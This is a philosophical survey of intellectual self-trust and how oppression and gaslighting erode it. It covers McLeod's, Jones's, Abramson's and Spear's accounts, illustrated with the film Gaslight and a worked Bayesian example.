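Some people keep strong self-trust through years of contempt, which seems to count against the claim that oppression lowers it. McLeod's best reply is that her mechanism predicts exceptions. A dismissal doesn't lower someone's self-trust if she knows that her listeners would have dismissed her anyway. It has less effect if she gets different responses elsewhere or has an independent way to check her judgment.

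In *Hemorrhaging trust*, Hanyok (2025) writes that being a physician wasn't enough to make others take her symptoms seriously during a life-threatening miscarriage. Some patients now call this experience "medical gaslighting". She concluded that others can dangerously dismiss any patient, especially one without privilege, and not that her own judgment had failed. Her medical training presumably helped her reach that conclusion, since a patient without it would have had less reason to question other people's lack of concern.

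Groups can do something similar for people without professional standing. Stoljar reports Benson's suggestion that members of marginal groups develop their own norms through grassroots activities such as consciousness-raising. In a miscarriage support group, Anna would meet people who treated her grief as normal, and their confirmation might restore her confidence in describing it. Jones later called such confirmation "seconding".

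So McLeod can say that oppression tends to lower self-trust and that the exceptions are people with other evidence to rely on. But if her defenders can always assume that a confident person has had support somewhere, no case could count against the theory. They should predict in advance who will keep their self-trust, for instance that women whose friends have also miscarried will doubt themselves less than women without such friends. They can draw such a prediction from individual narratives like Anna's, but they can't use those narratives to test it.

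A woman who keeps her self-trust by ignoring everybody is a harder case for McLeod. Suppose she ignores fair doctors as well as prejudiced ones, and her judgment about her own pregnancy happens to be excellent. Her self-trust is well grounded but unjustified, because ignoring all criticism isn't a reliable way to keep an accurate view of oneself. McLeod writes in the notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can't be good autonomous agents without being justified in trusting ourselves to be so. The woman falls short of that standard, although she is deciding well and by her own values while the people around her try to talk her out of it. McLeod could answer that this woman won't notice when her judgment starts to fail. That is a good reason to worry about her later decisions, but it doesn't show that her current decision isn't her own.

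## Jones's account, 2012: intellectual self-trust and social power

Some people lose confidence because nobody believes them, unlike McLeod's Anna, whom nobody accused of lying. Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker who criticised Foley) analysed this disbelief as a form of injustice in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her 2007 book on epistemic injustice. In 2012 Karen Jones argued in *The Politics of Intellectual Self-Trust* that people's trust in their own minds is open to the same kind of injustice.

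### How disbelief can cost someone knowledge

In the central case of testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because he is prejudiced about her social identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells Miranda Fricker's example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée Marge suspects Ripley, who has the rings Dickie told her he would never take off. The rings are good evidence and Marge is right, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. If he had doubted her through an innocent mistake, he would not have done her an injustice.

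Miranda Fricker thinks the main harm is the insult to Marge as someone who can know things and tell others about them. Other harms follow if the same person is repeatedly insulted in this way. She may miss a promotion because her managers think she lacks judgment. She may also lose confidence in her beliefs generally, and lose knowledge as a result.

The simplest way to lose knowledge is to stop believing something true. If Marge let Greenleaf talk her out of her suspicion, she would no longer know that Ripley was involved, since knowledge requires belief. She might instead keep the belief but decide that she tends to imagine things. That thought is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, and on many views of knowledge she would no longer know. This second route is more disputable, because a nervous pupil who gives the right date while convinced that he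 is guessing may still know it. A third effect is slower and harder to notice. Someone who expects to be wrong gives up on questions early, so she never acquires knowledge that she could have had.

All this depends on how hearers' disbelief gets into a speaker's view of herself, and that in turn depends on what self-trust is.

### The traveller and her passport

Jones rejects two views of intellectual self-trust. One, roughly Foley's, is that it is a disposition to rely on one's methods of forming beliefs. The other is that it is a set of beliefs about which of those methods are reliable. Her main example is a traveller who distinctly remembers putting her passport in her bag and would say, if asked, that her memory is good, but who keeps opening the bag to check.

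The traveller is a counterexample to the belief view, since she rightly believes that her memory is reliable and still doesn't trust it. Her case doesn't clearly refute the reliance view, because she relies on her memory for the time of the train and the name of the airline but hardly relies on it about the passport if she keeps looking. Tanesini therefore changes the case. Suppose the traveller talks herself into keeping the bag shut all the way to the airport, and does the same on every later trip until it becomes a habit. She now relies on her memory and believes that it is reliable, but as long as the doubt nags at her she doesn't fully trust it. Tanesini isn't sure that real people with such compulsions could manage this, but the case only has to be conceivable to show that reliance and belief together are not enough for self-trust.

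The philosopher Nancy Daukas suggested that people like this instead have a deep belief in their own unreliability, which conflicts with what they say. If so, self-trust could still consist of beliefs. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, answers with an example from Patricia Greenspan. A woman once traumatised by a dog is afraid of Fido, who is old, arthritic and toothless. She keeps away from him, as she would if she believed him dangerous. But she doesn't say that he is dangerous or warn anyone else about him, so she lacks too much of what usually goes with that belief to count as holding it. Similarly, the traveller would happily tell her sister from memory where the spare keys are, which she wouldn't do if she secretly thought her memory was poor.

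This reply works for the traveller, but many people whose self-trust has suffered from prejudice are not like her. Perry's patient, who has heard all her life that uneducated women can't make medical decisions, may well believe it. Jones accepts that such beliefs often accompany self-distrust and denies only that they always do. She also concedes to Daukas that she was too quick to dismiss accounts on which belief is one part of self-trust. She defends starting from odd cases by arguing that a breakdown reveals separate parts that we don't notice when everything runs smoothly.

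### Seeing reasons to check

Jones holds that self-trust is a stance towards one's own ways of thinking, partly cognitive and partly affective (emotional). Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, quotes her description of it as an "attitude of optimism about one's cognitive competence". Her account is close to McLeod's definition without the part about moral integrity, and she applies it one domain at a time.

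It also helps with the old puzzle of how anyone could trust her own memory, which has no will and makes no promises. In earlier work, Jones analysed trust in another person as optimism about that person's goodwill, together with an expectation that they will respond to one's dependence. Barker points out that people can be optimistic about other things, including their memory, though it would make no sense to resent their memory when it fails.

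Optimism here affects how a person experiences questions as well as her mood. Someone who distrusts herself in a domain experiences questions in it as risky, much as a nervous walker sees a path as slippery. The possibility of error stays at the front of her mind, and Jones thinks this is enough to explain why she hesitates to assert things, discounts her own judgment when someone disagrees, and broods on her competence. So self-trust shows in what a person treats as a reason to recheck a conclusion, revise it, defer to someone else or withhold judgment.

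Suppose Leila keeps the accounts for a housing charity, and four things come up on the last day of March. Her total for the month is £90 more than the bank's. A trustee who has never read a balance sheet says the heating figure "feels high", although Leila checked it against the bill that morning. The auditor disagrees with her about how to record an unusual grant. The board asks what the new roof will cost, but no builder has sent a quote yet.

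When Leila's self-trust is calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches her competence, she rechecks the total. A difference that is divisible by nine often means someone has swapped two digits, and she finds that she entered £560 as £650 and corrects it. She leaves the heating figure alone. She defers to the auditor, who has seen many such grants, and declines to guess about the roof.

If she trusted herself too little, she would still find the swapped digits, but she would take them as proof that she can't add. She would recheck the heating bill three times because of the trustee's remark, and might ask the trustee what figure to put down. She would also defer to the auditor, as she would to almost anybody.

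With too much self-trust, she would blame the bank for the £90, tell the auditor that he had misread the rules, and give the board a price for the roof. She would be right about the heating figure, but only because she never reconsiders anything.

How often someone rechecks is a poor measure of calibration. Another bookkeeper might recheck as often as the calibrated Leila but choose the wrong things, going back over the heating bill and ignoring the £90. In a later reply about groups, *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, Jones (2021) describes calibrated self-trust both as self-trust that is neither too high nor too low and as a tendency to recognise good reasons for rethinking and ignore spurious ones. Someone like the other bookkeeper can have about the right amount of self-trust and still fail the second test, which is the more useful one.

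If self-trust is a way of seeing reasons, good evidence of competence may do little to restore it. Leila could look at ten years of clean audits and still feel that this year's accounts are about to go wrong. Jones says that lining up your prizes and reasoning from past success won't cure an acute loss of self-trust. Too much self-trust can be just as hard to correct. Jones thinks that someone can believe she is unreliable in a domain and still see little risk of error there, much as smokers know that smoking is dangerous but don't have the danger in mind as they reach for a cigarette. Graphic pictures on the packet are meant to remind them of it. Someone who asks herself whether she is really reliable may also unwittingly answer an easier question, how she feels about her competence. Her answer will then confirm the level of self-trust she started with.

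Jones argues that prizes don't help and that people need slow practice in responding differently. Her evidence about prizes, which she calls anecdotal, comes from conversations with feminist philosophers about crises in their careers. She also allows that she may have been too pessimistic, since some psychological research suggests that motivated people can retrain their quick reactions over time.

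### Seconding

El Kassar quotes Jones's claim that "our intellectual self-trust is created interactively", as parents, teachers and friends whom a child trusts confirm the results of her thinking. Jones calls this confirmation seconding. For example, a child says there are seven ducks on the pond, and her father counts them and also gets seven. Praise such as "clever girl" would show her that he is pleased with her, but his matching count gives her some evidence that she can count.

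Adults need seconding too, as when someone says in a meeting that the delivery dates don't add up and a colleague builds on the point. Jones counts some disagreement as helpful in the same way, since a colleague who argues carefully against the point shows that it was worth arguing with. The damage comes from ignoring the point or changing the subject.

Leefmann (2021), in *Social Exclusion, Epistemic Injustice and Intellectual Self-Trust*, uses a Brothers Grimm tale to illustrate how badly people can need seconding. Clever Elsie falls asleep in a field, and her husband Hans throws a fowler's net hung with bells over her. She wakes confused by the jingling and unsure who she is, so she goes home and asks through the locked door whether Elsie is inside. Hans says yes. Elsie concludes that she can't be Elsie, and none of the other villagers will let her in. Her intelligence doesn't protect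 her, since she remembers the way home and reasons validly from what Hans tells her. Leefmann notes that the tale could also be read as a case of gaslighting.

Social power affects self-trust through seconding because people don't second judgments according to merit. Colleagues may respond with silence when a junior nurse is right about a dose, yet nod when a consultant is wrong about it. Over the years, the nurse gets less confirmation than her competence warrants and the consultant gets more. Neither need notice anything unfair, because each seems to have learned from experience. This is how Jones can hold that unjust relations lower self-trust among the subordinated and raise it among the dominant. The nods are as uninformative as the dismissals of prejudiced listeners in McLeod's theory, since the consultant would have received them whether or not he was right.

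Social power should matter less for questions people can check on their own. McLeod had already allowed that independent checks protect people, and the surveyor alone on her island has plenty of them, such as seeing whether a pool is dry in August. It is much harder to check without other people whether an argument is good, a joke was cruel, or a partner agreed to something on Sunday. If Jones is right, contempt should do the most damage to self-trust about questions like these, and researchers could test that.

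Jones's account is mainly causal because it holds that other people create and sustain self-trust. El Kassar mentions Zagzebski's contrary view that everyone starts with some self-trust, but adds that even this would need other people's support to last. Jones also says that seconding "scaffolds our cognitive ability". If people think better when others check and develop their ideas, someone whom colleagues ignore will become less reliable as well as less confident. Her low self-trust could then match her actual reliability. The injustice would be her loss of competence, and raising only her confidence would make her overrate herself.

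### The loop between credibility and self-trust

Jones thinks that lost credibility and lost self-trust feed each other. For the person whom others disbelieve, the loop runs like this.

1. Hearers' prejudice leads them to believe a woman less than they should.
2. After enough of this, she sees more reasons to doubt her own judgment.
3. She therefore speaks hesitantly and gives way early when someone disagrees.
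4. Hearers take her hesitation as a sign that she doesn't know, and believe her even less.
5. Their disbelief gives her further reasons to doubt herself, as in step 2.

Miranda Fricker argues for step 1 by pointing out that stereotypes can affect hearers who reject them. In her example, a woman who believes in equality still dislikes female politicians. This makes it likely that testimonial injustice is common, but only research could establish how common.

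Step 2 depends on Jones's account of seconding. The step is plausible as a tendency, though Leefmann notes that exclusion can also provoke people to resist. The crises feminist philosophers described to Jones are consistent with step 2, but she had no comparison group, and many philosophers with every social advantage presumably have crises too.

Step 3 is nearly true by definition, because Jones counts hesitation among the marks of self-distrust. Whether anyone else can hear the hesitation is an open question. Some people who are full of doubt have learned to sound certain, and for them the loop would stop at this step.

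Step 4 needs evidence most. It is also the most interesting step, because it doesn't require prejudice. A fair-minded stranger may reasonably take hesitation as a sign of ignorance, which it often is. So prejudiced hearers early in a woman's life could lead fair hearers to find her less credible later, and those fair hearers would not be committing testimonial injustice. Miranda Fricker describes power that works without any particular person exercising it, as when a group tends not to vote although nobody is keeping its members away. The later part of the loop could work this way.

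Being disbelieved can spoil a speaker's delivery by making her emotional, not just hesitant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greenleaf's treatment turns Marge into the emotional woman he took her for, which makes his judgment look correct. A speaker who gets angry because nobody listens may lose credibility while remaining sure of herself.

Even if every step holds, the loop needn't continue until she has no self-trust left. Suppose early disbelief lowers her self-trust by 10 points on some scale, and each loss leads, through hesitation and fresh disbelief, to another half as large. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20, twice the first loss. Let *r* be the size of each loss as a fraction of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, a first loss of *L* grows to a total of *L*/(1 − *r*), and she keeps some self-trust if she started with more than that.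 If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until she has none left. Jones's argument gives the direction of these effects but not the size of *r*, which probably differs a good deal between someone with one dismissive boss and someone who meets the same contempt at work, at home and at the doctor's.

Jones's loop also includes the people who disbelieve others. The consultant, whose colleagues have agreed with him too often, sees few reasons to defer to anyone. When the nurse questions his dose, he doesn't see her doubt as a reason to check it, so he dismisses it and she loses a little more confidence. Jones's view of what self-trust is implies that his excessive self-trust will lead to this dismissal. Whether high status usually makes self-trust excessive is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by profession, since a pilot whose crew must challenge his errors gets corrections that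 a consultant may not.

### Can an attitude be unjustified?

If self-trust were a belief, we could ask whether the evidence supported it. Feelings don't seem open to the same question. Seasickness, for example, can't be unjustified. So if self-trust is partly a feeling, it seems that Jones can call the nurse's self-distrust painful or harmful but not mistaken.

Jones replies that the attitude is more than a feeling because it includes the person's pattern of seeing reasons to revise, revisit, defer or withhold. This pattern explains what the person does, and it can be mistaken. For example, a bookkeeper who reopens the accounts because an ignorant trustee frowned has treated the frown as a reason when it isn't one.

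On this account, self-trust is still different from a disposition to rely on oneself. The traveller who keeps her bag shut relies on her memory without trusting it, because she keeps seeing reasons to look inside until she reaches the airport.

It is less clear what the feeling adds. Tanesini argues that we need feelings in order to stop thinking. Suppose I have evidence for a conclusion and wonder whether it is enough. I could deliberate about that, but then I would have to decide whether I had deliberated enough, and so on without end. Tanesini concludes that a feeling of certainty has to close the question at some point. Her argument shows at most that something other than deliberation must close it, and she allows that the process is often automatic and unconscious. Someone might calmly notice reasons to recheck everything, and Jones should say that this person lacks self-trust too. Jones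 seems willing to accept this, since she later argued that groups, which have no feelings, can trust themselves.

Barker defends the rationality of an affective attitude in another way. On his view, a person who is optimistic about a method presumes that its reliability would be good for her inquiries, that she will get this benefit by acting as if it is reliable, and therefore that it will be reliable. These presumptions are meant to make sense of her trust without proof of reliability, which nobody has time to obtain. But wanting a method to work is no evidence that it does, and an arrogant man can presume the same things about his own judgment. Barker's account explains how self-trust can be intelligible without a belief in one's reliability, but we still need Jones's distinction between good and spurious reasons to separate the nurse from the consultant.

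Jones also compares self-distrust to an optical illusion, in which a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. The appearance is inaccurate, but the person who sees it is not being irrational. The comparison fits the nurse fairly well, because her sense that she is probably wrong misrepresents her competence, yet she is not to blame for having it.

The comparison is harder to apply to Ruth, who can't tell whether Daniel's denials are reliable. If they aren't, someone who responded only to real signs of error would ignore them. But as far as Ruth can tell, a sincere witness whose memory is at least as good as hers has contradicted her, and that is normally a good reason to think again. If calibrated self-trust means responding well to the reasons one seems to have, Ruth could have it and still give up one true memory after another.

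## How gaslighting attacks self-trust: Abramson and Spear, 2014–2019

If a careful person can lose her self-trust by responding to the reasons she seems to have to doubt herself, someone who wants her to lose it can supply those reasons. Psychoanalysts were discussing such treatment as "gaslighting" in the early 1980s, and philosophers have since argued about how it works. Kate Abramson holds that the gaslighter relies on manipulation, and that questions about evidence and credibility are mostly irrelevant. Andrew Spear replies that a gaslighter can't succeed unless his victim finds him credible.

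### Gregory and Collier

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and the 1944 film of it. The film begins after someone has strangled Paula's aunt, a famous opera singer, in her London house. According to the synopsis by the American film channel TCM, Paula moves to Italy and ten years later agrees to marry Gregory, a pianist she has known for two weeks. He persuades her to live in her aunt's old house. She doesn't know that he is the murderer or that he has come for the aunt's jewels. In the evenings he says he is going out on business, then climbs a back staircase to search the attic. When he lights the gas there, the lights dim in the rest of the house, and Paula hears footsteps overhead.

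Gregory tells Paula that she is imagining things, and he fabricates evidence that she is losing her mind. Abramson (2014), in *Turning up the Lights on Gaslighting*, describes how Gregory takes a brooch out of Paula's purse so that she will doubt her clear memory of putting it there. He also plants his watch in the purse, accuses her of stealing it, and finds it in front of friends he has already warned that she is unstable. Throughout, he sounds worried about her health. He wants her committed to a hospital as insane so that he can have the house to himself.

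Collier's methods in the 1952 film *Pat and Mike* are simpler. He would prefer his fiancée Pat, an expert golfer, to give up her career and devote herself to being his wife. He often tells her he is worried about her golf. She is winning a championship until he turns up for the final round. Just before an easy last shot, she looks up, sees his worried face, and loses. On the train afterwards, he suggests that she has worked long enough and they should bring the wedding forward. Pat says she feels like a flop he is rescuing, and would rather wait until she feels less "carved up". He offers to take charge, and she answers that she has to be in charge of herself. When she asks for time to think, he warns her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

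Gregory and Collier each want a woman to stop relying on her own judgment and accept his. Gregory does this by giving Paula false evidence about her memory. Collier offers Pat little evidence, but she loves him and he lets her see that he might withdraw from her. Abramson builds her theory mainly on cases like Collier's, while Spear thinks a theory must also fit Gregory's.

### Destroying someone's standing to disagree

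Abramson defines gaslighting, roughly, as emotional manipulation aimed at making someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are groundless, typically to the point of being crazy. The gaslighter needn't be conscious of this aim. Gaslighting nearly always takes many incidents over a long time, and often several people take part. It also differs from dismissing someone. A man who rolls his eyes at a woman's complaint and walks away doesn't take her seriously, whereas a gaslighter stays because he wants her to stop taking herself seriously.

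Gaslighters usually accuse their targets of being crazy, paranoid or oversensitive, which suits this purpose. A person who is paranoid is in no condition to tell whether she is wrong, so she cannot look again and correct herself as someone who is merely mistaken could. If Pat accepted that she was only fit to be looked after, her reasons for playing golf would not matter, however good they were.

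Abramson then asks why anyone would want to do this to another person. The obvious motives don't seem sufficient. If Collier wants a wife who will give him all her attention, he could look for one without a career. Another of her examples is Liz, an executive whose new boss has been quietly cutting her out of decisions. When she confronts him, he has a plausible explanation for every incident. He could have stopped there, but he adds that she is too sensitive, perhaps a little paranoid, and might like a few days off. Abramson concludes that gaslighters can't tolerate even the possibility that certain people will challenge them. Their only sure protection is for the other person to have "no standpoint from which her words might constitute genuine disagreement".

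This explanation fits people who keep arguing long after they have got their way. It is less convincing as a general claim about motives, since Collier presumably wants to marry Pat in particular, and people often pursue ordinary aims by cruel or clumsy means. Abramson supports the claim with a psychiatrist's description of gaslighters rather than a study of them. The explanation also fits Gregory poorly, since he could put up with any amount of disagreement from Paula if he had the jewels. Abramson calls him an evil caricature and acknowledges that everyday gaslighters seldom have such a clear aim, but his case is still awkward for the explanation because his behaviour gave gaslighting its name.

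Abramson is more persuasive when she argues that gaslighters' motives are usually muddled. Collier wants Pat too unsure of herself to resist him, but he also wants her to want to marry him, which takes a fairly stable will. In another of her cases, Jean-Paul Sartre might have liked Simone de Beauvoir to be in awe of him, but her awe would mean little, and might not last, if she lost all confidence in her ability to judge a philosopher. Abramson thinks gaslighters want incompatible things, rather than aiming for just the right amount of damage.

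### Demands backed by threats

On Abramson's account, the gaslighter gets his way by making a demand and backing it with a manipulative threat. Collier demands that Pat see her situation as he does. When he opens the newspaper, he lets her know what she might lose by refusing.

Abramson denies that gaslighting is mainly about credibility. Spear collects her reasons in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2019). When a gaslighter says "That's crazy", he is making a blunt pronouncement, not inviting his target to reconsider. If she offers evidence against it, he attacks her capacities and motives more broadly instead of examining the evidence. Abramson argues that he isn't asking her to take his word for anything either, because that wouldn't explain his threats, which give her a "motive for assent". She also thinks it misleading to treat gaslighting as testimonial injustice, since a prejudiced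 hearer gives a speaker too little credibility, whereas a gaslighter tries to leave his target with no credibility to assess.

The argument from threats is weaker than it looks. Salesmen often combine a pitch with pressure, and they can still want customers to believe the pitch. Threats might also work by making it hard to think, so that the target doesn't notice how poor the gaslighter's reasons are.

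One of Abramson's own examples, taken from de Beauvoir, also counts against her account. De Beauvoir recalls presenting Sartre with a theory of morality she had worked out, which he "ripped" to shreds in a three-hour argument. She admitted defeat because she had come to think that her reasoning was shaky and that many of her opinions rested on prejudice. She then wrote that she was no longer sure whether she thought at all. She describes no threat. Sartre's arguments seem to have given her all the motive she needed to doubt her ability to think, although they could at most have shown that this theory was bad. Abramson lists the episode among her illustrations of gaslighting, though one could deny that it is one. She later returned to the subject at book length in *On Gaslighting* (2024).

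### Why the victim has to believe him

Spear accepts most of Abramson's description of what gaslighters want, and he argues that this aim makes credibility important. Gregory could silence Paula by killing or drugging her, or he could convince everyone else that she was mad. None of this would be gaslighting unless it changed how she saw herself. Since he wants to change a belief, he can try to do it in the ordinary way, by giving her what look like good reasons.

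Gregory does this to Paula. She takes him to be a reliable judge of what goes on in the house, and he points out missing objects that she can't account for. Spear would still call this gaslighting even if Gregory had never threatened her.

He also finds that the gaslighter typically wants his victim to accept two claims. One is that she can't trust herself, and the other is more particular, such as that she hid the brooch or should give up golf. Once she accepts the general claim, the gaslighter can use it as a premise in every later argument. He no longer needs to explain where the brooch went, because her protest that she never touched it now counts as further evidence that she forgets things.

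Spear then makes the stronger claim that credibility matters in every case of gaslighting, including Collier's. Telling someone that she doesn't see a situation properly implies that the speaker sees it better, even if he shouts it or doesn't believe what he says. If Pat seriously doubted Collier's view of her life, he might still frighten her into marrying him, but he couldn't get her to think less of her own judgment. Spear counts gaslighting as an epistemic injustice in Miranda Fricker's broad sense because it wrongs the victim as someone capable of knowledge, whether or not the gaslighter also commits testimonial injustice.

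The stronger claim follows fairly easily if self-trust is a belief. Spear describes it as a tacit or explicit belief that one's faculties are in working order, and builds on Zagzebski's view that such trust is natural and rational but can be defeated. The claim follows less easily on Jones's account, where the traveller believes her memory is reliable but keeps checking her bag. Suppose a woman decided years ago that her husband lies about everything. She gives his word no weight, but he has jeered at her memory so often that she photographs the cooker before she leaves the house. He has damaged her self-trust without being credible to her. Spear could reply that she must have believed him once, or that this is a different kind of damage. The first reply is probably true of many marriages, but showing that it is true of all of them would take some evidence.

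### A disagreement about one's own mind

According to Spear, a victim of gaslighting faces a special kind of disagreement between epistemic peers. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed, good at reasoning and free of bias. Suppose two friends are splitting a restaurant bill evenly, and one calculates in her head that each owes £31 while the other gets £34. On the conciliatory view, each should become less confident, since neither has reason to favour an answer just because it is her own. On the steadfast view, the disagreement alone doesn't require either to lower her confidence, and the one who reasoned well may stand by her answer.

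The friends can redo the sum. Paula can also recheck her memory of the brooch, but Gregory is disputing whether her memory works. As in the sceptic's circle, she can't answer him without using the faculties he has challenged.

The steadfast view does not rescue Paula because, as Spear points out, people sometimes ought to accept this kind of news about themselves, whichever view is right about restaurant bills. It would be arrogant, for example, to ignore a close friend who says that one has been misremembering things lately and that this could be the start of Alzheimer's disease. Gregory imitates such a friend, and his air of concern makes the imitation more convincing.

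Two kinds of defeater are involved here. Spear's example is someone who believes the French Revolution began in 1778. If an eminent historian tells him it began in 1789, he has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think his belief false. If he learns only that the website where he read the date is full of errors, he has an undercutting defeater, which removes his reason for believing 1778 without giving him a reason to think it false. The watch in Paula's purse is a rebutting defeater for her belief that she didn't take it. Her supposedly failing memory is an undercutting defeater, and it is much more useful to Gregory because it gives her reason to doubt every memory she has, including those he hasn't disputed.

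Paula therefore can't keep trusting both her own mind and Gregory's sincerity and good sense. If she stops trusting herself, she can keep her view of her husband. People face a milder version of this choice whenever someone they trust contradicts them. For that reason, the philosopher Kirk-Giannini warns that some later definitions of gaslighting, which centre on such a dilemma, risk being too broad.

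Carr's point that thorough self-distrust undermines itself applies here, and Spear mentions a similar paradox in a footnote without trying to resolve it. If Paula distrusts her own mind, she ought to have less confidence in her husband Gregory too, since she used that mind to conclude that he is honest and observant. Gregory therefore needs her to keep trusting her opinion of him while she doubts everything else.

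### How the evidence can mislead a careful person

An example with invented probabilities shows how much depends on that opinion. Suppose Paula considers three explanations for the strange incidents in the house: her memory is failing (probability 0.05), Gregory is staging them (0.01), or they are ordinary mishaps (0.94). An incident like the missing brooch has a probability of 0.5 under each of the first two explanations and 0.02 under the third.

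After two such incidents, she multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the incidents on that explanation, treating them as independent:

- Memory failing: 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
- Gregory staging: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025
- Neither: 0.94 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000376

Dividing each figure by their total gives her new probabilities. The last row of the table adds a visitor, who tells her he has seen the lights dim too. Suppose he would say so with probability 0.9 if Gregory is staging things and 0.05 otherwise.

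| | Her memory is failing | Gregory is staging things | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| After one incident | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| After two incidents | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| After the visitor | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The two incidents rightly convince Paula that something is going on, but they don't help her decide what, since a failing memory and a scheming husband would produce them equally often. She began by thinking a failing memory five times as likely as a scheming husband, and the ratio is still 5 to 1, as it would be after twenty incidents. So her prior trust in Gregory determines which explanation she favors. If she had started by giving each explanation a probability of 0.05, she would now put each at about 0.49.

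Paula makes no mistake in these calculations. She trusts her husband and follows the evidence he arranged, and so concludes that her memory is probably failing. This supports Spear against Abramson's claim that without threats the target would have no motive to assent.

The visitor's report changes Paula's mind because it is eighteen times as likely if Gregory is staging things as if he isn't. In the film, the visitor is Brian Cameron, a Scotland Yard detective whom TCM describes as an unexpected ally. He is with Paula when the gaslight dims, and he sees it too.

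This helps explain why gaslighters isolate people. Keeping Paula at home prevents her from meeting anyone who could tell her which explanation is right, even though it doesn't make any single incident more convincing. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, calls cutting a victim off from her wider community an effective gaslighting strategy, and argues that third parties can help her regain her standing in it but can also make things worse. Adkins (2019), in *Gaslighting by Crowd*, argues from the same film that gaslighting relies on reinforcement from outside the couple, particularly in public settings such as workplaces.

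Having friends present doesn't always help Paula. Those who see Gregory find the watch in her purse could honestly report that it was there. But they would have seen the same thing whether she stole it or he planted it, so their report should leave the 5 to 1 ratio unchanged. To Paula, it probably feels like several people agreeing with Gregory. A friend who only repeats what Gregory has said adds no evidence either, since agreement is evidence only if the person agreeing has checked for herself.

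A more devoted wife would need more evidence to suspect her husband. If Paula had started with a probability of 0.001 that Gregory was staging things, and 0.949 that neither explanation was true, the visitor's report would raise the probability of staging only to about 0.26. A second visitor's independent report of seeing the lights dim would raise it to about 0.86.

### What the numbers leave out

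The calculation covers only reasons that bear on whether Paula's memory is failing, but much of what happens to a victim of gaslighting has no bearing on that question. Love comes first in Abramson's list of the means of pressure gaslighters use. Part of its effect could be included in the calculation, since loving someone gives a person some reason to take his opinions seriously. But people who love someone also want him to stay, to think well of them and not to be unhappy. When Collier opens his newspaper, Pat learns nothing new about her competence, so no probability changes, but she now strongly wants the argument to end.

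Dependence can even give Liz a reason to believe that she is oversensitive. She might keep her job if she agrees that she is, but her boss, who sees her every day, would probably notice if she were pretending. Abramson compares her to the flight attendants in Arlie Hochschild's book *The Managed Heart*, who learned to be happy on the job because passengers could spot a forced smile. It might be safer for Liz to make the gaslighting succeed by really believing that she is oversensitive.

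Fear has a similar effect. Someone who dreads the next accusation may accept an explanation just to end the discussion, or may be too anxious to compare explanations.

Other influences would change Paula's starting probabilities. Abramson describes a sexist norm of self-doubt: people expect women to be less sure of their views and perceptions than men. A woman who has absorbed this norm might start by assigning a probability of 0.15 to her own memory failing, when about 0.05 would be right. The ratio would then be 15 to 1 before Gregory had touched the brooch. Even if she reasoned just as well as before, she would end up thinking even worse of herself.

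So Abramson and Spear each explain a kind of case that the other can't easily explain. Evidence alone can undermine the self-trust of a woman like Paula, who has no special reason to give in. Pressure matters more in a case like Pat's, since losing one golf match is very poor evidence that somebody can't run her own life.

### Spear's norm

Spear thinks Pat would make a mistake if she gave up her self-trust for Collier's sake. He proposes a basic norm that a person should accept that her judgment has failed across the board only for epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that make it more likely that her judgment has failed. Wanting to save a relationship or a job is a prudential reason, which concerns what would be good for her.

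Spear doesn't rely on the view, held by many philosophers, that prudential reasons should never decide what anyone believes. He allows that it may be fine for a sick woman to believe, against the odds, that she will recover, if the belief makes her illness easier to bear. But he thinks self-trust is a special case. Suppose Pat gives up all trust in her own judgment so that Collier will stay. She can then no longer trust her judgment that keeping him is good for her, because that judgment is also her own. Spear argues that no prudential reason can be good enough if acting on it destroys her ability to weigh prudential reasons.

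This argument would also apply to epistemic reasons. If a doctor convinces a man that his judgment has failed completely, he can no longer trust his judgment that the doctor's evidence was good. Yet Spear thinks that people can be right to accept such a diagnosis. The difference must be that the diagnosis is evidence that the man's judgment has failed, while Collier's newspaper isn't evidence of anything about Pat. That seems correct, but it is true of evidence in general and doesn't depend on anything special about self-trust. Someone who thought that prudential reasons could sometimes justify a belief might still ask why this belief should be an exception. Liz, for instance, might be much worse off if she went on trusting herself.

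The norm covers only a person's general ability to grasp ordinary facts, so it doesn't stop anyone from deferring to an expert or to a friend with better eyesight. Spear says it may not be so bad if someone accepts another person's account of last night's party to avoid a painful argument. In a footnote, though, he admits that he finds it problematic if she changes her mind and doesn't just drop the subject.

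This exemption matters for Ruth because Daniel has only disputed one conversation at a time and has never told her that her mind has failed. If she gave way each time to keep the peace, and came to believe his version, she might not break the norm on any single occasion. But after three years, she would have given up most of her trust in her memory without ever deciding to.

### Does the norm blame victims?

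Spear accepts that some victims who give up their self-trust for bad reasons are partly responsible for doing so, under two conditions. The victim must have enough reason, given what she knows about herself, the gaslighter and their situation, to go on trusting herself. She must also be psychologically capable of recognising and responding to those reasons. He thinks that many victims probably fail at least one condition, and that a victim's responsibility never reduces the gaslighter's.

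Paula isn't responsible on this view, at least until Cameron turns up, because her evidence was misleading. Pat has much better reasons to trust herself, since she was winning until Collier arrived. If she had given in on the train, her responsibility would depend on whether a tired and unhappy person could still have appreciated those reasons.

The two conditions may seldom hold together. Early in a relationship, a woman can still think clearly about her partner's remarks, but she has heard too few of them to see a pattern. By the time the pattern is plain, he may have worn down the abilities she would need to recognise it. There could be a period when she has both enough evidence and enough confidence, but it will often be short.

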